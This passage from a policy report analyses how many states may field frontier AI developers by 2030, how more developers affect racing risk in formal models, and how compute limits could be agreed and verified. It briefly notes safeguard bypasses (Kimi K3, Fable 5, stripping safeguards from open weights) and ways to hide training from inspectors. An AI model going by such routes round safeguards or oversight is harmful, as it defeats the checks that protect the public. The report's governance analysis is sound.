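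Most of the adjustments now raise the success rate. The cost of a fixed capability falls instead of rising. Followers can learn what to do from distillation and published methods, and by 2030 they will be able to rent or download AI agents that can do much of the engineering. Private investors may be more willing to fund the lower cost. Scarce chips still reduce the candidates' chances, and so do open weights, because a country that only adapts foreign models never learns to train its own. A rate of 80% seems reasonable, which gives 5.6 successes.

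Some states outside the seven will probably qualify too, and Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Taiwan are plausible candidates. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 21 projects training models from scratch in June 2026, all of them below the frontier. Allowing for one or two more states brings the total to about nine, with an 80% chance that the number is between five and 14. Fewer states than that will actually train such a model, because better ones will probably be free to download by then.

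Forecasts of the number of models support the same conclusion. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. One company can make many models, so these figures don't translate directly into a number of states, but many models will clearly pass a threshold set at today's frontier within a few years.

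### The case for lasting concentration

Some analysts would consider even a one-in-six chance for the other seven too high. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They point out that the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each, while xAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 newer ones. Song and colleagues note that only 32 countries have any AI data centres.

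Frontier model production is also becoming concentrated in fewer countries. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each country's share of the total, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized countries. For organisations producing frontier models, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 countries to 1.8. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample, American ones 68 and the rest of the world 17. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, and the sample uses a much looser definition of "frontier" than this report does, but a strict definition would leave the rest of the world with even less.

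There is a good economic reason for this. The leaders have the most customers, whose payments help fund the next model, and a government that can rent that model has little reason to spend billions on a worse one. The argument's weak point is that it holds only if governments can go on renting. Most of the data come from before June 2026, when the US government showed that they might not be able to.

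### The case for a multipolar field

In a paper on investment in defence technology for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects the AI race to spread to more countries, citing four trends. Investors and armies are putting money into AI with military uses. AI companies are working more closely with their own governments, which makes foreign customers distrust them. More governments want sovereign AI. Investors worry that the leading companies are overvalued.

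The best evidence is that some buyers already accept a costlier or less mature product from a supplier they trust, which Bego calls a "sovereignty premium". The European satellite internet company Eutelsat had struggled to compete with Starlink, but its orders grew in 2025 after reports that the United States had threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that the United States would suddenly restrict their access to important technology, and it did so three months later.

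The premium could give Mistral or a Korean developer the protected customers that Japan's computer makers once had. But Eutelsat's network is still less advanced than Starlink, so it is evidence that a country can be independent while lagging behind the leaders, not that it can match them. Bego mostly expects the same in AI. He separates the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries will do better in the last two. Similarly, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects the advantage of moving first to be limited in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology. A multipolar market of that kind could exist with only two states at the frontier, and it fits well with nine states being able to match the best AI of 2026.

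Overvaluation is the trend most likely to change the number of states at the frontier. If investors lost patience and the leading companies had to cut spending, the frontier would advance more slowly and followers could catch up. A deep and lasting cut might double the chance of a third state reaching the frontier, but it would also hurt followers that rely on the same investors, including Mistral.

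Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative and looks only about a year ahead. The paper also excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If AI soon does most AI research, the leaders' advantage could grow too fast for any sovereignty premium to offset.

### What forecasting platforms have asked

Two questions on Metaculus, where volunteers estimate probabilities, are about the number of leading AI labs rather than the number of states that have one. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) drew an estimate of six. The other question was how many new companies would, before 2030, become leading labs within two years of their founding. Forecasters gave 45% to two or three and 41% to none or one, so they expected newcomers, but the question didn't cover where those companies would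 be based.

Two other forecasting questions show how much the answer depends on the definition of a frontier developer. Forecasters gave an 85% chance of "yes" on *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023). Metaculus resolved it as "yes" on 6 September 2023, probably because Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released its largest Falcon model that day. The same question about China, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), wasn't resolved as "yes" until May 2024. By that definition the Gulf had a frontier developer before China did, though three years later the Gulf is clearly not ahead.

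RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of at least 10^27 training operations, to be reached before June 2027. In December 2025, the consensus forecast in the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was an 81% chance that an American organisation would train such a model by then and a 55% chance that a non-American one would. The second figure is high for a field that two countries dominate, though one Chinese company reaching the threshold would be enough.

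### How far to trust the record

The 20% base rate is uncertain even if the table is right, because there are so few cases. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the true rate could easily be between 11% and 30%. They were neither, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The choice of cases matters as much. The table may miss some failures, because people remember Airbus and Concorde better than the computer projects that ministries quietly closed. If it missed ten failures at moving frontiers, the rate would fall to 6 in 40, or 15%. The table also leaves out South Korea, which now leads the world in memory chips, and Taiwan, which leads in manufacturing advanced processors, because they aimed more at exports than at self-sufficiency. Both had a lot of early government help, and including them would raise the rate to 8 in 32, or 25%. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all caught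 up in electronics by selling to demanding foreign customers. A forecaster who thinks AI resembles chips more than airliners should be more optimistic about South Korea in particular.

The attempts also affect one another. Airbus absorbed most of the French, German and British airliner industries, so one success ended three separate efforts. A European AI project could likewise absorb Mistral. China's open-weight models give other countries better material to learn from, but also less reason to start their own projects. A single American order restricting chips could stop most of the candidates at once, or persuade several to pool their money. The chance that three or more states will have a frontier developer therefore depends more on a few events that would affect all seven candidates than on each candidate's small, separate chance.

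## What more developers do to racing

In most formal models of AI races, an extra developer that is level with the leaders makes a disaster more likely. A developer that is years behind changes the leaders' behaviour much less, though it may cause harm of its own. So a third state at the frontier, which is unlikely by 2030, would affect racing differently from the larger group of states that will reach today's frontier late.

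### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. The winner builds a very powerful AI, and the winner's precautions determine how likely that AI is to cause a disaster. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
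- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of precaution. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The largest possible difference in capability between teams is µ. When µ is 1, that difference is worth as much as dropping every precaution. As µ rises, capability matters more and dropping precautions matters less.

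Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team took every precaution, the weaker one could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to the weaker team, compared with 0.5 for letting its rival win. So the stronger team lowers its safety to 0.6, where the weaker one would gain nothing by overtaking it. The weaker team would have to lower its safety to 0.3 to catch up, which is worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the stronger team win (0.6 × 0.5). The stronger team therefore wins with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its capability lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

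Adding three more teams with capabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 changes nothing, because the runner-up is still at 0.4. If one of them is at 0.65 instead, the lead shrinks to 0.05, the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

### When an extra team raises the risk

Because capabilities are random, a newcomer is sometimes close to the leader. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average chance of disaster when no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know. In the table, k is 1 + e(n − 1).

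| Capabilities each team knows | Chance of disaster | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 if µ is at least en |
| Only its own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) | k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) if µ is at least k |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | Add (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) if µ is at least e |

The formula for teams that know nothing is the easiest to derive. Each team wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that probability by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en).

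With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

If teams know everyone's capabilities, an extra team always raises the average risk. If they know none, an extra team raises the risk if µ is below e(n + 1). Otherwise, the risk is zero with or without the extra team.

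If each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can lower the risk. Having more rivals pushes teams to cut safety further, but only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, a third team raises the risk when µ is below about 2.7 and lowers it when µ is higher. For a fourth team, the threshold is about 3.9.

Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams will certainly make matters worse when µ is low. But by their own formula, if teams hardly mind losing, with enmity below 1/(n² + n + 1), an extra team lowers the risk even at low µ. For two teams, that threshold is one seventh.

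AI developers today are closest to the case in which every developer knows the others' capabilities, since anyone can test released models. Developers know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A parameter m sets how decisive a lead is:

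chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × score 1) / (e^(m × score 1) + e^(m × score 2))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter to overall safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives two reasons. Losers tend to be weaker developers, which in the model cut more corners on safety, and every developer is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

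The economist Li Gan models the speed of development directly. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all of them. Gan starts from a scenario in which three labs racing at full speed take 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then changes the number of labs:

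| Labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan assumed the 75%, so the pattern is more informative than the levels. The third lab adds 22 percentage points and the fourth only six, partly because labs can't go above 95%. A newcomer can do more damage when there are fewer than four labs.

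Gan assumes that every new lab has its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Splitting it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so the race again becomes faster and riskier. A new national AI programme falls between these assumptions. It brings government money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, but it competes for the same scarce Nvidia chips.

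In the fixed-pool model, firms in a large enough market keep racing even when they expect that reaching the goal will do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

The same article describes an exception to the rule that newcomers make a race worse. A government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could lead its private competitors to be more careful too. Whether a national developer would have that effect depends on why its government founded it. A programme meant to catch up with the Americans within a few years would probably behave like any other competitor.

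### A level rival and a trailing one

How much does a leader lose by slowing down while a rival races on? *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a formula that can answer this for a frontrunner and a laggard. A country that races gives up some safety and gains 0.15 on the scale that measures the frontrunner's lead. If only the laggard races, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−(lead − 0.15)/σ))

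where σ is the uncertainty about how technology will develop. Set σ at 0.1 as an illustration. If the two are level, the frontrunner's chance falls from 50% to 18% when it pauses and its rival doesn't. If it has a lead of 0.5, its chance falls only from 99.3% to 97.1%. A leader that far ahead has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

Gan's contest model shows the same effect with lags measured in months. If three labs arrive together, each has a 33% chance of winning. A fourth lab that arrives at the same time lowers each lab's chance to 25%. If the fourth arrives eight months later, roughly the lag of Chinese developers, the first three each have a 28% chance, and if it arrives three years later, they each have just under 33%. On these figures, a developer eight months behind is still a serious competitor, while one three years behind barely changes the other labs' chances.

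Most of the national programmes outside the United States and China are in the trailing group, so their effect on the leaders should be small. The leaders also already have close rivals. The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each keeps its place for only a few months. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to three shrinks the average lead from µ/3 to µ/4, while going from eight to nine shrinks it only from µ/9 to µ/10.

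A distant follower could still affect the leaders in two ways. First, the leaders may not know how far behind it is. American scientists raced to build the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany was close to having one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. Second, a race can continue after the rival that prompted it is no longer a threat. The earlier draft adds, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

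A leader may also care what happens once the follower catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader may hold back until the follower catches up, and then both keep pace with safety research.

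Between these extremes, either outcome is possible. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that will race forever earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing from the start, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the follower to do the same after catching up.

A follower can exploit a leader's pause only if it can make progress on its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that followers erase a lead faster when they rely little on knowledge spreading from the leader. A developer that depends heavily on distillation would therefore threaten a paused leader less, because it would soon run out of better outputs to copy.

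### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

So far, a close race has looked more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a clear lead can be more dangerous if the follower is desperate and nearly good enough to win.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives the best chance of winning but the highest risk of disaster. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely.

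Whether a gap or a tie is riskier depends on the product of enmity and how well the follower's less advanced technology works. If the product is very low, both states wait until deployment is safe. If it is somewhat higher, the follower waits until it catches up, and a tie is riskier than a gap. If it is high, the follower gambles on technology it doesn't fully understand. Catching up would then make the follower more careful, because it could get the same performance at less risk.

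The follower's decision also depends on how dangerous the gamble is. In an example with fairly low enmity, one possible outcome is that the follower waits once the risk of disaster from its best version exceeds about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too.

When several outcomes are possible, these results describe the safest one, and they hold only for certain ranges of the other risks and the speed of learning. They also hold with more than two states. A race with one leader and two followers is safest when enmity is fairly low or the followers' technology is poor, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and that technology works well. For values in between, two leaders and one follower can be safest.

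By this account, China is a more worrying follower than Canada or Japan. It is an adversary of the United States, and its models are good enough to be useful in a conflict. Canada and Japan have less reason to gamble because they are American allies, and less ability to do so because their models are much weaker. Stafford and colleagues make a similar comparison between Russia and Britain.

### Shorter leads or a smaller prize?

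A long lead gives developers time for safety work, and they lose that time if a new rival catches up. But more rivals might make it harder for anyone to win outright, which would shrink the prize and give developers less reason to take risks.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) offers some support for both sides. Forethought expects that merging Western AI projects into one would reduce racing among Western developers, though good regulation might do so as well. A larger American lead over China would also give the United States more room to slow down. But a merger might not enlarge the lead, because China could respond by centralising its own work and speeding up.

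Forethought's main worry about a merger is that it would concentrate power. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose abuses. At worst, a small group could seize permanent control. Several competing projects would sell access to more people and act as separate centres of power. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

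So a loser has less to fear when several developers remain strong. *Racing to the Precipice* would represent this as lower enmity. When teams know everyone's capabilities and µ is small, the risk depends on e(n + 1). A third team therefore leaves the risk unchanged if it reduces enmity by a quarter, and a fourth does if it reduces enmity by a further fifth. These reductions are large, but possible if the alternative is permanent domination by one winner.

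Gan tests a narrower version of the argument, about commercial rewards. In his model, the prize for winning makes up 60% of the industry's value with two labs, 50% with three and about 43% with four. Each lab still races harder as the number of labs grows, because there are more rivals to take the prize from and each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

That result depends on dividing a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the pressure to win the prize peaks at three labs and then falls. The total risk still rises with each added lab up to five, the largest number Gan tests.

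Making the race less decisive works much better. If each month of head start counts for half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three labs falls from 75% to 49%, slightly below the 53% for two labs in the original race. A head start counts for less when customers can easily switch to a later model, or when followers can offer most of what the winner offers a few months later.

A trailing developer may therefore be better for safety than one that is level with the leaders. It doesn't change the distance between the leaders, but it can shorten the time during which the winner can supply something nobody else can. This benefit would disappear if AI sped up AI research so much that the winner pulled far ahead. It also depends on the trailing developer not taking dangerous risks.

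Competition can also raise safety standards. Forethought points out that rivals have reason to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers can probably tell whether a model leaks their data, but not whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

### Do followers cut safety?

In tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, which is some evidence that trailing developers release models with weak safeguards. They also often publish their models' weights, which lets users retrain the models to remove the safeguards. Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral have all published weights, while the leading American developers keep their best models closed.

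A developer that is behind has a reason to publish its model's weights, because free weights attract users who would otherwise choose a better model. Publishing weights can mean taking less care over safety, but it also lets outsiders study the model closely, and a weaker model may be safe enough to publish.

The leaders' safeguards do not always hold either. Amazon's researchers got around those on Fable 5. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition is driving AI companies into a race to the bottom on catastrophic risks, which would make poor safety an industry-wide problem. Showing that followers are worse would require comparing how much testing leaders and followers do before releasing models of similar capability.

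A follower may also have an easier job because it can watch what goes wrong with the leaders' models before releasing its own. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. But they also find that a rush to deploy is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related, which could apply to developers that build on the same open-weight models.

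If a country is several years behind, the leading developers will already have found many of the problems its models are likely to have. Whether its own developers fix those problems will depend on how much of the leaders' safety work is public and whether anyone makes them use it.

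## Agreements and verification with more developers

Developers in a race might all prefer to slow down together, but they would have to agree on a limit and be able to check that the others kept to it. Agreement gets harder as more states have developers, though less so if a few of them cause most of the danger. Checking depends more on who makes the chips than on how many states have developers. Nine states that all buy chips from Nvidia might be easier to monitor than two states if one of the two makes its own chips.

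### Why more parties make a deal harder

The political scientist Kenneth Oye explained in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) why states cooperate less easily in large groups. More governments have more differences to settle. The chance that at least one will break the deal, on purpose or because it can't control its own companies, also rises. And it becomes harder to punish only the cheater. If two states agree to pause training and one secretly resumes, the other can resume too. If nine agree and one cheats, a state that resumes in response also hurts the seven that kept their word, and they may give up on the deal.

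An agreement that requires unanimity gives every party a veto. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept is 81% with two states, 59% with five and 39% with nine. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The economist Mancur Olson described the temptation to free ride in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose, for illustration, that AI development threatens every developer with harm worth 10, each developer causes an equal share of the danger, and a developer loses 3 by holding back. With two developers, each avoids 5 of harm by holding back, which is more than it loses, so it would hold back whatever the other did. With four, each avoids only 2.5, which is less than it loses, so it would rather rely on the others to hold back, even though each would gain 7 if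 all four did.

The number of developers matters less when some cause much more of the danger than others. If two out of ten cause 45% of the danger each, each reduces the harm to itself by 4.5 by holding back, and doing so is still in its interest even if the other eight carry on. The example leaves out what a developer loses when a rival overtakes it, which matters little if the other eight are years behind but a lot if they are close.

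Oye therefore proposes starting with a deal among the few states whose restraint matters most, or setting up an institution to monitor all the parties so that each government doesn't have to check on all the others. More parties can also make more trades possible, as in the package deal that won approval for Ariane.

### Five navies and 48 nuclear suppliers

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 shows that five powers can agree on important arms limits. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, scrapped many ships and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years.

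The Washington treaty limited fewer types of ship because all five powers had to agree to it. France had asked for twice the battleship tonnage it got, and it accepted the lower figure only on the condition that the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of smaller ships. The powers then competed in building cruisers. At London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit total cruiser tonnage, but France and Italy refused to sign that part, so the limit applied to only three of the five powers.

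Outsiders also put pressure on the limits. Germany, which had not signed, began a small, fast battleship in 1929. France answered with a bigger one, and in 1934 Italy started two that were bigger still. The London treaty had an escape clause that let a party build more if an outsider's ships threatened it. But the limits ended because Japan decided in December 1934 to leave, since it wanted equality with the United States and Britain. A demand like that could also have ended a treaty between two powers.

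The treaties also needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that battleships were huge, took years to build and were usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Small violations of the tonnage limits could escape notice, but the British navy thought they hardly mattered.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a different kind of cartel, whose members restrict what they sell. Seven states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 after India's nuclear explosion and agreed on rules within about two years. None could have achieved much alone, because a supplier that refused a sale would have lost it to a competitor. West Germany had just agreed to sell Brazil both uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction plants.

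The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, which has let China block India's admission since 2016. But as more countries learned to make nuclear equipment, staying small would have left more suppliers outside the group's rules. A. Q. Khan's network, for example, sold centrifuges from Pakistan, which was not a member. If more countries learned to make AI chips, a cartel for them would face the same choice between admitting new producers and leaving them outside.

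### Whom the 2026 proposals would bind

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

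*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal calls for an agreement among AI labs. The agreement would therefore bind only the labs that accepted it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer on board. OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't measure perplexity without access to the model, but they may be able to detect the chips and electricity that a large training run needs.

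According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would commit governments to keeping AI under human control, being open about its risks, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

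The G20 includes the United States, China and all the other candidates to host a frontier developer except the United Arab Emirates. It also includes many states with no prospect of hosting one, and it decides by consensus. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. By Olson's reasoning, those two matter far more than the rest, and an agreement between them that others joined later would probably achieve more than a vague text that everyone could sign at once.

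The other commitments of 2026 are mostly American. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House meeting and says the administration was considering making the accord binding. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

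*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is one of the easiest agreements to reach because it needs only two parties and neither has to give anything up.

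The number of states a limit must bind also depends on how long the limit stays at the same level. If the leaders stopped at the capability of late 2026, other states would reach that level one after another. On the estimate given earlier, the agreement would need to cover two states now and about nine by the end of 2030. OpenAI's rising limits would keep the number lower, because other states would still be trying to catch up with the leaders, but would also gain less time.

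That is an argument for preparing early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a coordinated pause gets harder as more actors become able to do frontier development. It recommends that states build the means of stopping AI development before they need them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing automated AI research.

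### How well the Seoul commitments have held

The broadest promises AI companies have made so far date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

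In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. All twelve had signed at Seoul.

| Country | Companies that signed | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
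| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Nine of the eleven American signers had kept this promise, compared with three of the nine others. Spreading development across more countries could therefore lower compliance even as more companies sign. The sample is small, though, and some companies without a framework, such as IBM, had less reason to write one because they were not training frontier models. Publishing a framework also doesn't prove that a company follows it.

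Many important developers never signed the commitments. Of the seven leading Chinese developers that CNAS counts, only MiniMax and Zhipu signed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among those that did not. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. California now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, which should help in the United States but doesn't apply to companies that do no business there.

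### How to check a limit on training

A limit on training compute is easier to check than one on capability, because a big training run needs many chips in operation for months. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its full speed performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. Inspectors can use that figure to work out how many chips a cheat would have to hide:

| Limit on undeclared training | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Approximate power needed |
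|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^27 operations | 400,000 | 1.7% | 560 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 0.03% | 11 megawatts |

The higher limit is roughly the level assumed earlier for the best model of late 2026. A secret cluster that could reach it would use as much electricity as a city, while one that could reach the lower limit would use no more than a large factory. A strict limit is therefore much harder to check than a loose one. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less.

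The limit would also have to fall over time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, a limit of 5 × 10^27 operations would have to drop to about 8 × 10^25 in four years to block the same capability. A cheater could then reach that capability with about 6,000 H100s.

Checking would start with chip records. Manufacturers know how many advanced chips they have made and who bought them. Inspectors could follow each batch from the factory to its data centre and look for missing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this works even against training spread over many small clusters, which inspectors looking for large data centres might miss. But the records have gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Someone who gathered all those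 chips in one place could exceed the higher limit in about seven months.

**Data-centre inspections** would then confirm that the chips were at their recorded locations. Inspectors could visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, could help them find suspicious sites elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

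Inspectors who count chips would also need **checks on what the chips compute**, since the same cluster can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and an inspector could rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

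Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a forbidden run used 1% of the chips on the official list. If inspectors picked 300 at random, the chance of missing the run would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The same sample size would work for a list of a hundred thousand chips or ten million, but inspectors wouldn't find chips that aren't on the list.

Finally, inspectors could rely on **people**. A large data centre needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviews, voluntary channels for reporting hidden chips, and sting operations against black-market buyers. It expects plenty of whistleblowers, because states would probably sign such an agreement only if many people already feared AI. Interviews and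 whistleblower programmes could start immediately because they need no new technology. But they depend on luck, especially in a dictatorship. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned of much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Inspectors could also have less time to catch a violation, because a training run may take months, whereas a battleship took years to build. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that discovering a forbidden run gives no warning if someone has already finished and copied the model.

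### Pairs of states or a common inspectorate

If every state inspects every other, n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own arrangement for visits, secrets and disputes. With a common inspectorate, each state needs only one arrangement.

| States | Pairs | Arrangements with a common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 |
| 14 | 91 | 14 |

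Two states don't need a shared inspectorate to save effort, and the United States and the Soviet Union generally did without one. With nine states, a shared inspectorate becomes hard to avoid. The number of visits depends more on the number of data centres than on the number of states, so inspecting nine states with a few large sites each might take less work than inspecting two states with hundreds.

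The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that a common inspectorate can cover many states. It applies safeguards in more than 180, on a budget of very roughly €150 million a year. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. They try to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing, which is eight kilograms in the case of plutonium.

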